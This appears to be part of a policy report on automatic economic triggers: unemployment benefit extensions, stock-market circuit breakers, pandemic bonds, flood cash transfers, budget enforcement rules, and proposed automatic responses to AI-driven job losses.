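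Adding the early trigger never improved targeting, regardless of the tiers and ending used with it. It fires when unemployment has started to rise but may still be very low, so some of the extra weeks go to people in fairly healthy labour markets.

Congress also did better than the automatic designs. Its extensions covered about as much long-term unemployment as the four-tier design without an early trigger, or the three-tier design with 26 early weeks. For the same total cost, more of its weeks of benefits fell in weak labour markets. So its delays and political bargaining did not, on average, misdirect the money.

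However, this way of scoring favours a late start. If Congress waits until unemployment is near its peak, the weeks of benefits it pays for will fall in bad labour markets. Missing the people who ran out of benefits during the wait lowers its coverage but makes its targeting look better, even though an early trigger is meant to help those people. The score also excludes any jobs that earlier spending might have saved, and the coverage figures assume that longer benefits don't change how hard people look for work.

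Whether benefit extensions come from automatic triggers or from Congress makes a fairly small difference to the economy as a whole. Gorn and Trigari estimate that extensions lowered unemployment by at most 0.36 percentage points in the Great Recession. The timing of an extension matters much more to someone about to lose the last of their income.

### Lapses and sudden endings

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues do not conclude that Congress should keep deciding case by case. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014 the maximum number of extra weeks fell from 67 to zero at once. A family that loses its benefits in January may be unable to pay that month's rent even if the benefits return in March, so these gaps matter more than a 15-year average suggests.

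The uncertainty does harm even when benefits continue. In *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance* (Dizikes 2022), Gruber says that Congress often waits until the last minute to decide whether to extend benefits, or decides a week or two after they have expired. Workers who can't tell whether they will get benefits next month have to cut their spending. People who still have jobs may also save more as a precaution. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, citing work by the economist Rohan Kekre, suggest that a predictable system could support total spending by reducing that saving.

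Automatic designs can also end abruptly, as Minnesota's did. With three tiers, a state's extra weeks would fall from 52 to 39 and then to 26 as unemployment came down, but the last step would still be from 26 to zero. A soft landing protects people already collecting the extension, but it means some payments continue after the job market has improved. Congress could write the same protection into a temporary programme.

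Finally, the economists warn that "past behavior is no guarantee of future legislative performance". The simulation shows what Congress did in two recessions, but a future Congress might do less, or nothing. A trigger is insurance against that, so its value depends partly on how likely a deadlock is. The five months without a supplement in 2020 suggest that the risk is not near zero.

### Why triggers look expensive

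Congress hasn't adopted automatic extensions, even though they might cost about the same as the ones it passes anyway. This is partly because of how CBO has to estimate the cost of a bill. CBO compares the bill with current law, which contains no future emergency extensions, and allows for the chance of a recession.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of a recession in the next ten years, and a new trigger would then pay out $100 billion. The expected cost is $60 billion, which counts against the bill when legislators vote. Without the trigger, the estimate for emergency benefits is zero until the recession comes and legislators pass an extension, perhaps for the same $100 billion. Legislators who support the trigger therefore have to defend $60 billion of apparent new spending with no immediate benefit to show for it.

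Gruber considers this a main reason why triggers never pass, though he doesn't blame CBO, which is following its instructions. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues suggest comparing a trigger with what Congress has usually done. By that standard, the three- and four-tier designs cost little or nothing extra. An argument for the current method is that the alternative would require CBO to guess how future legislators will vote, and would make any benefit that Congress tends to renew look free.

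The American Enterprise Institute reached a very different conclusion about cost. It found that the Wyden–Bennet plan would have kept federal benefits payable in every state for nearly two more years around the Great Recession, whatever the state's own unemployment rate. The two findings are compatible because they concern different triggers. Some designs cost almost nothing extra because they would have paid about as much as Congress did. A more generous design would increase spending, and legislators should expect the cost estimate to reflect that.

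### A shock unlike past recessions

The result applies only partly to a sudden wave of layoffs caused by AI. The 18 designs all change how long benefits last, a decision that can often wait. Someone who loses a job in early January in a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits won't need an extension until July, so Congress has about half a year to act. In a state with 12 weeks, benefits run out in late March. They run out even sooner for people who were already out of work when the shock began.

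Higher weekly payments help from the first week, so a delay does more harm. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese (2019) proposed an automatic extra $50 a week whenever Extended Benefits are in force, because it would reach new and long-term claimants at the same time. The 2022 simulation did not test such a measure. The pandemic provides better evidence, but it is mixed. Congress raised payments before the existing trigger could have taken effect, then left people without the supplement for five months.

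Congress also acted in those recessions because the trouble was easy to see. AI could put many people out of work in a few occupations while output grows and other employers keep hiring. Legislators from places with few layoffs might see no emergency. An unemployment trigger and the economists' measure of targeting would also have trouble with this situation. A vacancy for a nurse makes the labour market look healthier, even though a former customer-service worker can't fill it.

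Something similar is already happening on a small scale. In November 2026, 28% of unemployed Americans had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. Berger points out that the share rose mainly because short-term unemployment fell, so it is not a sign of a worsening market. But long-term unemployment hardly changed over a year in which the overall rate fell. In a state with the national rate of 4%, none of the 18 designs would have given the long-term unemployed an extra week of benefits.

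If AI permanently reduced the demand for some kinds of work, a trigger based only on the level of unemployment could keep benefits going for years, while one that also compared unemployment with earlier years would eventually switch them off. Legislators would have to decide whether displaced workers need longer benefits, retraining or some other support, and they couldn't settle that from the record of 2001–2015.

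Whoever makes the decision, the payments will go through the state systems that failed in 2020. Evermore argues that Congress should repair regular unemployment insurance before a wave of AI layoffs instead of adding another emergency programme to it. Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to fight fraud and speed up payments, then cut that funding by half in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration took back some of the money states had already received.

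## How do automatic rules misfire?

An automatic rule can make a shock worse, start too late to prevent much of the damage, or never take effect because legislators cancel it. The best-documented cases come from stock markets, disease control and the American budget. Similar rules have also worked well, and they differ from the failures mostly in where the designers set the trigger and what action it sets off.

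### China's four-day circuit breaker

A market-wide *circuit breaker* is meant to stop panic by halting all share trading when prices move by a set percentage in a day. China introduced one on 1 January 2016, a few months after its CSI 300 share index lost 45% in one summer. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

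Jian, Zhu and colleagues record in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, it reached the 7% limit and the market closed. On 7 January the index hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the second at 9:58, so investors had only about 13 minutes of trading that day. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

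The usual explanation is the *magnet effect*. Suppose a fund needs to sell a large holding during the afternoon. Normally it would sell in small batches to avoid pushing the price down. But if the market has fallen 4.5% and will halt at 5%, the fund may sell everything at once for fear of being unable to sell later. Other funds do the same, and their sales trigger the halt. In China the pressure to sell early was probably greatest after the first halt, when a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day.

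Jian and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second prices of index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the index. As the index neared a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely. Traders also wanted to trade more urgently, while the supply of orders to trade against stayed about the same. In a comparison period without a circuit breaker, which included a move large enough to have triggered one, distance from the limit made no difference. But Jian and colleagues found no change in the general direction of prices or in ordinary volatility as the index neared a limit. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by contrast, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) predict a steep rise in volatility near the limit and report data that support their model. The studies agree that a magnet effect exists but disagree about its form.

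The Chinese evidence covers only four trading days in a market that was still fragile after the 2015 crash. A spokesman for the regulator said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Jian and colleagues point out that no major economic news broke that week, which makes it harder to blame the slump on anything else. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* notes that individual investors do most of the trading in China, so professional traders elsewhere might react differently.

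### The same device in New York

American exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. As COVID-19 spread in March 2020, the index triggered the 7% halt on four days in less than two weeks, including 16 March, when it did so one second after the market opened.

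The halts went smoothly. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Price quotes also became steadier after trading resumed. The index fell further on all four days, to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, but never reached the 13% limit. The group concluded that prices were moving toward equilibrium and that neither limit was causing them to fall. It drew no conclusion about the 20% limit because it lacked data.

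The exchanges were judging their own rules, with advice from large trading firms, and the market might have calmed down without a pause. Other studies give their conclusion some support. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them* found that prices were more volatile immediately after the market reopened, but that people traded more and bought more of the worst-hit stocks. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether so many pauses were necessary during "a major fundamental shock". A pause gives traders time to absorb bad news but doesn't fix the underlying problem. The evidence that the halts did no serious harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they calmed the market.

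It took American exchanges 24 years to arrive at the present limits:

| Year | Limits | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12% and 19% | The market rose, so the same number of points became a smaller percentage |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | In October a fall of only 4.54% halted trading, and a fall of about 7% closed the market for the day |
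| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | In May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes, without a halt |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500 | Four halts in March 2020 |

After the 1997 closure, the exchanges and their regulator decided that the two limits had been too low and too close together, and that this might have added to the selling. China's regulator repeated this design in 2016, 18 years after the United States had given it up. Its limits were low and only two percentage points apart, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The American history also shows why a law shouldn't set a trigger as a fixed amount that growth or inflation will erode.

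### Pandemic insurance that paid late

In 2014 donors were slow to raise money to contain Ebola in West Africa. The World Bank responded with the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was supposed to get money to the poorest countries faster (World Bank 2020). Much of the money was to come from *catastrophe bonds* and similar contracts. Investors in these bonds receive interest, but if a specified disaster happens they lose some or all of the money they lent, which goes to the countries that need help.

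COVID-19 did not meet all the conditions for a payment from the World Bank's pandemic bonds and swaps until three months after the outbreak in China came to light. Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m* reports that the last condition, on how fast cases were growing, was met on 31 March 2020.

| Date | Step | Days since 31 December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | Case growth meets the last condition | 91 |
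| 16 April | An independent firm confirms that payment is due | 107 |
| 27 April | The facility's steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached the countries | 274 |

The steps after the trigger took up to 183 days, twice as long as the wait for the trigger. A more sensitive trigger would have helped, but some countries would still have waited months for their money.

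31 March was less clearly too late for the poorest countries than for the world as a whole. They had 4,653 known cases that day, or 0.62% of the global total. By 24 April they had 35,195, and Artemis thought the money might still arrive in time to be useful. But early money helps most when an outbreak is small enough to contain, and these countries' known cases had grown more than sevenfold before the facility decided how to divide the money. The sum was also small, averaging about $3 million a country, while the World Bank Group was committing up to $160 billion to the pandemic by other means. The facility closed in April 2021.

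Strict conditions keep down the interest on a bond of this kind, because investors would demand more if they could lose their money over an outbreak that soon died out. A growth test protects them from that loss, but it makes affected countries wait for the money until there is proof that the disease is spreading.

### Cash before the flood

A scheme in Bangladesh that same summer paid out before the worst of the damage. In July 2020 the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) sent money to 23,434 very poor households along the Jamuna River because forecasts showed that an extreme flood was coming. Each household received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food. The pilot built on methods that WFP and the Red Cross had developed in the country, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*.

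*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the trigger's two stages. The first required a forecast, ten days ahead, that the river was more than 50% likely to stay above its one-in-five-year flow for three days. That happened on 4 July, and WFP began phoning households to check their details. The second required a five-day forecast of water 0.85 metres above the official danger level. That happened on 11 July and released the money. More than half the households were sent their cash on 14 July, and on average it arrived seven days before the flood peaked locally. Similar aid the previous year arrived 100 days after the flood's peak.

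WFP could not randomly choose who got the money during an emergency, but an administrative shortcut created a comparison group. Bangladesh had 16 mobile payment services, and WFP had time to sign a contract with only one, bKash, so households on the same aid lists without an active bKash account received nothing. Ten to 12 weeks later, Pople and colleagues surveyed by phone 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded.

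Children in the households selected for cash were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before the survey. The adults who answered reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a second, smaller survey, people in the cash group were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They also moved family members and livestock to safety more often, bought more food beforehand, and lost fewer possessions.

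These results are persuasive but not conclusive. The cash group was slightly better educated, and the researchers had no record of incomes or assets before the flood. They controlled for education and compared households within the same village, but people who keep a payment account active may differ in other ways. The study also compares cash with no cash, so it cannot prove that the same payment would have done less good later. The best evidence for paying early is how people used the money, since animals have to be moved to higher ground before the flood arrives. The transfer may have worked partly as a warning, because only 60% of the excluded households said they had received a warning.

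The pandemic facility and the Bangladesh scheme both had rules and money in place beforehand, but the facility waited for harm to accumulate, while the Bangladesh scheme acted on an accurate forecast and could pay people by phone within days. No comparable forecast exists for a new disease. The facility could still have saved some of the time it lost after the trigger by settling each country's share in advance.

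### Rules that legislators override

Kydland and Prescott showed why a government can gain by binding itself, but a legislature that passes a rule can usually pass another law to escape it. Congress has done this repeatedly with rules meant to control public spending.

Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, used to set doctors' fees with a formula called the sustainable growth rate. If spending on doctors' services exceeded a target, the formula reduced later fees to bring spending back to the target. Spending first exceeded the target in 2002, and fees fell by 4.8%. Congress blocked every later cut, passing 17 laws to do so between 2003 and April 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments*. Meanwhile the gap between spending and the target kept growing, which made the postponed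 cuts harder to accept. Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, according to Hahn and Blom's *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)* (2015).

The 2010 pay-as-you-go law applies the same idea to the wider budget. The White House budget office keeps a running total, on two scorecards, of what new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. A law that adds $40 billion over ten years, for example, puts $4 billion a year on the ten-year scorecard. If either scorecard shows a net increase at the end of a session of Congress, the President must order a *sequester*, a largely uniform cut to every programme the law does not exempt.

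No President has had to order automatic spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. From 2010 to 2025, Congress passed 82 measures that kept some or all of their costs off the scorecards and five that reset the balances to zero, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Together these removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year scorecard. Some of the exclusions were part of the original design, which exempts anything Congress designates as an emergency. Congress wrote most of the rest into later laws.

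The largest balance on the PAYGO scorecard came from the 2025 tax law, which added about $3.4 trillion. The required cut would have been $415 billion in one year, more than was available in the programmes open to cuts, as the Congressional Budget Office (2025) had warned. *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, estimated that about $165 billion could be cut, including $45 billion from Medicare. Congress set the balance to zero in November 2025, in the law that ended a government shutdown.

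A rule of this kind can still influence legislators even if it is never carried out. The Committee says pay-as-you-go has kept many bills that would increase the deficit from being considered. Phil Gramm, a former senator who helped write the first sequester law in 1985, said its aim was to have the threat "force compromise and action" (Congressional Research Service, *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process*, 2025). But the threat becomes less credible each time legislators cancel the cuts, and a cut too large to carry out is hard to take seriously at all.

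The sequester of 2013 did take effect. In 2011 Congress had asked a bipartisan committee to propose ways to reduce the deficit by at least $1.5 trillion over ten years. Automatic cuts would follow unless a committee plan worth at least $1.2 trillion became law. The committee failed, and Congress delayed the cuts by two months and made them $24 billion smaller. On 1 March 2013 President Obama ordered cuts of $85.3 billion, which a spending law later that month reduced to $80.5 billion, by GAO's count.

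The Government Accountability Office's *2013 Sequestration* (2014) found that the automatic cuts led agencies to reduce help with education, housing and food, delay investment in computer systems, and cut research grants. Seven agencies sent more than 770,000 employees home without pay for one to seven days. The agencies had planned poorly because they did not know until late whether the cuts would happen.

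Even this rule weakened with time. The automatic process was also supposed to lower yearly limits on other spending until 2021, but Congress raised those limits in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. For 2020 it raised the defence limit by $90 billion and the non-defence limit by $78 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019). Congress kept extending the cuts to benefit programmes to make up some of the cost on paper, so cuts that were meant to be temporary ran until 2032 by 2025.

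Congress needed a new law to stop any of these cuts, so procedure alone does not explain why only one set went ahead. A more likely reason is that both parties wanted to spare doctors and Medicare, whereas in 2013 they agreed that the cuts were bad but not on what should replace them. An automatic rule tends to stay in force when its opponents can't agree on an alternative.

Each rule in these examples takes money away, and the people who lose it lobby against the rule. A rule that pays laid-off workers would have supporters, so legislators might be more tempted to prolong it than to cancel it. Such payments could still be cut, since several governments weakened their automatic stabilizers during the eurozone crisis, when their people needed them most.

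### How to set a trigger

Anyone designing a trigger has to decide how likely a real shock must be before the government acts. Let *p* be that probability, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *L* the extra harm from responding late to a real shock. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because it is a mistake if there is no shock. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is better when the second is larger, which gives a simple rule:

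act if *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that real shocks occur in 2% of quarters. A warning signal catches 90% of them, but it also goes off in 5% of calm quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, the results would be:

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shock | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Calm | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, signal a real shock. The signal is fairly accurate, but calm quarters are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. One false alarm, such as the Sahm rule's in 2024, is therefore weak evidence against a trigger.

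If a false alarm costs 10 and a late response costs 40, the government should act when the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Here that chance is 27%, so it should act. Over the 1,000 quarters, acting on every alarm would cost 570 (490 for the false alarms and 80 for the two missed shocks), compared with 800 for always responding late. If the two costs are reversed, the threshold rises to 80% and the same alarm does not justify action. Acting on every alarm would then cost 1,980, compared with 200 for always responding late.

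Legislators can use this method without knowing the exact costs. Acting on this signal is worthwhile whenever a late response costs at least 2.8 times as much as a false alarm. People who disagree about the figures may still agree on whether the ratio is above 2.8.

The assumed frequency of shocks can matter just as much. If real shocks occurred in only 0.5% of quarters, an alarm would be right about 8% of the time, and the government should ignore it even with the first set of costs. Governments can use history to estimate roughly how often recessions occur, but any figure for a kind of shock that has never happened is a guess.

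A designer can also reduce the harm from a false alarm by starting with a small response. A 15-minute trading halt does far less harm than a full-day closure, so it should require much less evidence. American exchanges set the thresholds for the two 13 percentage points apart, while China set them two points apart. In Bangladesh, the first stage only started a round of phone calls. By the formula, its 50% threshold was right only if a wasted round of calls did as much harm as a late start. Wasted calls did little harm, so WFP could probably have started calling on a less certain forecast and gained some time.

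The formula assumes that the trigger does not affect the chance of a shock. The magnet effect violates that assumption, because traders who see a halt coming make one more likely. A designer therefore has to consider both how well the measure predicted shocks before the rule existed and how people will behave as the measure approaches the limit.

An extremely large *L* lowers the threshold so far that even a very poor signal justifies action. If a false alarm does 10 units of harm and a late response does 1,000, the threshold drops to about 1%. If a late response does 10,000, the threshold is 0.1%. In the example, the chance of a real shock is about 0.2% even when there is no signal, so under the formula the measure should stay on permanently and the trigger serves no purpose. People who expect catastrophe from a failing AI model can use this reasoning to support automatic shutdown on slight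 evidence, but the conclusion depends on an amount of harm that nobody has measured. A mistaken response may also be catastrophic, for instance if it disables emergency services. If both errors do 10,000 units of harm, the threshold goes back up to 50%.

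## What automatic responses to AI job losses have been proposed?

Most proposals for an automatic response to AI job losses use the unemployment rate as their trigger. If the rate passed a set level, the government would extend benefits, raise taxes on AI companies or spend more on creating jobs. None of these plans is law. Their thresholds range from 5% to more than 10%, so the same wave of layoffs could trigger one plan years before another.

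Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz and Representative Greg Casar, all Democrats, proposed three of the plans below. Anthropic published the fourth, and the last comes from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, by the mathematician Bayraktar (2026).

| Plan | Trigger | What starts | What ends it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | 8.5% unemployment | Up to 52 weeks of unemployment benefits | Recovery (exit level not reported) | A separate bill would tax data centres to fund help for workers |
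| Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Unemployment above 5% | Higher tax rates and more money for creating jobs | Lower unemployment brings the rates down, but a basic tax remains | AI companies |
| Schatz's planned bill | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Federal agencies give priority to jobs in grants, loans and regulation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's framework | About 5%, about 10% and record unemployment | More support at each tier, and rules on the pace of displacement at the second | Recovery, for the temporary measures | Mainly the federal government |
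| Bayraktar's surcharge | An index of gains and losses from AI turns negative | A tax on unusually high AI profits and a rebate to workers | The index turns positive | Large companies with AI profits |

### Wyden's longer benefits

Wyden released his bill on 23 October 2026 with Senators Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would make benefits last longer in downturns and set minimum standards for them. It would also pay a jobseeker's allowance to people who don't qualify for regular unemployment insurance, such as gig workers.

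If the bill's 52 weeks of benefits are the total everywhere, workers in some states would gain much more than workers in others. At 8.5% unemployment, a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits can already pay for 46 weeks if it has adopted the longest version of Extended Benefits, so its workers would gain six weeks. Workers in North Carolina would gain about 25. Regular benefits there lengthen as unemployment rises, reaching about 18 weeks at 8.5%, and the basic version of Extended Benefits would add about nine. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues used the same 8.5% threshold in their more generous designs, but they added 52 weeks to regular benefits, for a total of 78 in most states.

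Blake doesn't say whether the 8.5% figure refers to state or national unemployment, or whether shorter extensions would begin at lower levels. If it is the national rate, unemployment would have to more than double from November's 4% before anyone could collect for the full 52 weeks.

The bill expands one that Wyden introduced in July 2025, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025). It adds a programme called Transition Wages for people who lose their jobs to AI. Blake reports that they could receive up to 26 extra weeks of support while they retrain, and cites an article in the congressional news outlet Roll Call that mentions income support for up to two years. The bill's longer unemployment benefits would depend on the state of the economy, regardless of what caused a particular layoff, but Transition Wages would require someone to decide whether AI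 had displaced each worker.

To raise money for worker aid, Wyden has drafted a separate excise tax on data centre operators and would remove several of their tax breaks. The revenue would depend on data centre activity, which may not rise when layoffs do. If a slump in AI investment caused the job losses, the tax could bring in less just as more people needed help.

Neither unemployment bill has passed. The 2025 bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. The committee's release describes the 2026 text as a draft, but Blake and CBS News (*As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*) both reported that Wyden had introduced it.

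Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, as Harris (2026) notes in *The First 10 Things Congress Should Do for Working Families*, so they will run the committees from January. Bills from the current Congress will lapse then, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new bills could still be blocked by a Senate filibuster or a veto by President Trump.

### A tax that rises with unemployment

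Casar's bill would make the funding automatic. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that major AI companies would owe either a percentage of the value of their tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or a percentage of their revenue from AI services and from certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is larger. While unemployment is 5% or less, the rates would be 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue. A company with $10 billion worth of tokens and $12 billion of AI revenue would owe $360 million, because 3% of its revenue is more than the $200 million due on its tokens. The rates would rise with unemployment, though Osmonbekov doesn't give the formula.

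Representative Greg Casar wants the tax to fund a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits, unions and others for work such as building housing and caring for children and the elderly. Because companies would pay some tax even when unemployment is low, the agency would have staff and procedures in place before a crisis. Care services could probably hire sooner than housing projects, which take time to plan, so the extra revenue would not create housing jobs as quickly as unemployment benefits reach people.

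The tax would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI. AI companies would then pay more while their customers were cutting back, although the government would spend the money on jobs.

Casar introduced the bill on 6 August 2026, according to Thomson Reuters. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means.

Schatz's idea is vaguer. In February 2026 he was planning a bill to start "an automatic, whole of government response" to high unemployment, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). The bill would require grant and loan programmes, regulators and policymakers to give priority to the effects on employment, so its results would depend on what officials decided after the trigger. He was also planning a second bill, which would tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, with a living stipend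 and health benefits.

### How long each plan would wait

The thresholds matter most if job losses build up slowly. Suppose unemployment starts at 4% and then rises steadily, either by 0.1 percentage points a month or by 0.5. Leaving aside the time it takes to publish the figures, each plan would start after roughly this many months:

| | Slow rise (0.1 points a month) | Fast rise (0.5 points a month) |
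|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule, for comparison | 6 | 2 |
| Casar's higher tax rates | 11 | 3 |
| Schatz's response | 21 | 9 |
| Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits | 45 | 9 |
| Anthropic's second tier | 60 | 12 |

In the fast case, every plan would start within a year. In the slow case, unemployment would be 6.4% after two years, with about 60% more people out of work than at the start. By then, AI companies would be paying a higher tax and Schatz's instruction to agencies would be in force, but workers would have to wait nearly two more years for the 52 weeks of benefits. Recessions rarely unfold that gradually, but the spread of a new technology through the economy might.

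### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's framework covers more than the bills do, but less of it is automatic. For unemployment of about 5%, Anthropic recommends preparatory measures such as tax credits for companies that retain workers and move them into new roles. It also proposes investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies. As Anthropic acknowledges, these accounts would help little with sudden job losses because the money would take years to grow.

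At about 10%, Anthropic favours longer unemployment benefits and suggests reforming the trigger for Extended Benefits so that it applies automatically and uniformly across states. It also proposes monthly payments to displaced workers who have used up their benefits and to new entrants to the labour market who have searched for some time without finding a job, including graduates who do not qualify for unemployment insurance.

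The third tier, for record unemployment, deals with the possibility that work no longer provides most people with an income. Moving up to it would mean removing some earlier measures as well as adding new ones. Anthropic expects tools that tie a person's income to having a job to be phased out, because they could make it harder to adjust to a permanent fall in the demand for labour.

Of the measures in the first two tiers, the benefit extension is the one that would most clearly start without a new decision. For most of the others, governments would use the unemployment rate to judge when they should consider acting. Anthropic also wants officials to watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force, since jobs can get worse without disappearing. Most of the framework is therefore a contingency plan, and a government that adopted it would still have to make many decisions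 during the crisis.

The most contentious proposal is at the second tier, where Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to manage how quickly companies displace workers. It cites economic theory that governments should steer or stagger the introduction of a highly disruptive technology when they can't fully compensate the people who lose from it. The rules would have to apply to every company, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. As worded, the commitment could cover anything from longer notice periods to limits on layoffs.

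An unemployment rate of 10% looks too high a threshold for limits on displacement. Benefits can help people after they lose their jobs, but these limits can only protect jobs that still exist. American unemployment has reached 10% in only three periods since the Second World War: 1982–83, October 2009 and the spring and summer of 2020. Employers who expected the limits might also rush to automate before they took effect, as investors in China sold shares before a trading halt. The retention credits in the first tier avoid both problems because they would already be in force, although Anthropic concedes that such credits can also prop up unproductive companies.

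### Who sets the thresholds?

Anthropic sells AI systems to employers, so it has an interest in a high threshold for limits on displacement. That doesn't prove that 10% is wrong. Some of its other proposals would place obligations on AI developers, including Anthropic. For example, they would have to report how customers use their systems and how this affects workers.

Anthropic suggests that a small government unit should track AI's effects and flag the early signals that should trigger a response. Such a unit would judge the thresholds better than any developer, if it could get the developers' data. Anthropic itself says that one company's data can't give the whole picture.

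OpenAI, another leading developer, proposed in April 2026 that safety nets should expand once conditions pass defined thresholds. Its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), gives no figures and calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June and is offering research grants of up to $100,000 for work on these and related policies. The grants may produce useful evidence on where to set thresholds, but a government would be wise to pay for some research of its own.

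The companies have been less open about who should pay. OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the AI taxes under discussion in Congress.

Legislators may set a low threshold to make a bill look generous, or a high one to keep down its estimated cost.

### A surcharge that depends on a formula

Bayraktar's trigger is more ambitious than an unemployment rate because it is meant to distinguish a harmful AI boom from a beneficial one. In his model, automation raises productivity, but it can also cut the pay of the workers most exposed to it and send the profits to a small group of owners. Under optimistic assumptions, households' long-run consumption is 18% higher than it would be without automation. Under a deliberately pessimistic set, it is 51% lower. A tax on AI profits makes sense only if the economy is closer to the second case, so Bayraktar would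 switch it on and off with an index:

*D* = *λ* × (change in consumer spending) + *μ* × (change in exposed workers' pay)

The weights *λ* and *μ* represent how much policymakers care about each effect. The surcharge starts, or gets stronger, when *D* falls below zero.

For each extra dollar of AI profit, Bayraktar estimates that shareholders spend another 1.64 cents. The amount is small because the richest 10% of Americans own 87.4% of shares, and he assumes that they spend only 0.8 cents of each dollar they gain, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else. Higher pay across the workforce adds 0.5 cents, while exposed workers lose 2.5 cents. With both weights set to one, the index in cents is:

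*D* = 1.64 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −0.36

The surcharge would therefore apply today, but only just, and both pay figures are assumptions. If exposed workers lost 2 cents instead of 2.5, the index would be +0.14 and the surcharge would not apply. Bayraktar's ranges for the two figures give an index from −1.86 to +1.64.

The weights affect the result as much as the data do. With the original figures, giving exposed workers' losses a weight of 0.8 also produces +0.14. Whoever chose the weights would be deciding whether companies paid the tax, and few voters would notice a political decision inside a formula. An unemployment threshold is cruder, but people can understand and debate it.

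The tax would fall on a large company's profits above what it earned before adopting AI, to spare ordinary investment. Bayraktar accepts that a government would first need a reliable way to measure those profits. The company's profits might have risen for reasons other than AI, such as a rival's collapse.

Workers would get the money back through a tax credit or a payroll-tax rebate, and those who work in exposed occupations or have little wealth would get more. This would help people whose wages fall more than people who lose their jobs, since someone with no pay owes no payroll tax.

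In Bayraktar's model, doubling the rate of a tax on automation raises revenue by only 44%, because companies automate less. If companies responded similarly to the tax in Casar's bill, the money for creating jobs would grow more slowly than the tax rate as unemployment rose.

### A basic income that grows

The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs earlier suggested a payment that needs no threshold. Everyone would receive a small basic income, which would grow as labour's share of national income fell. Bayraktar cites official figures that put that share at 54.1% in early 2026. If the payment rose by $50 a month for every percentage point lost, a drop to 50.1% would add $200 a month.

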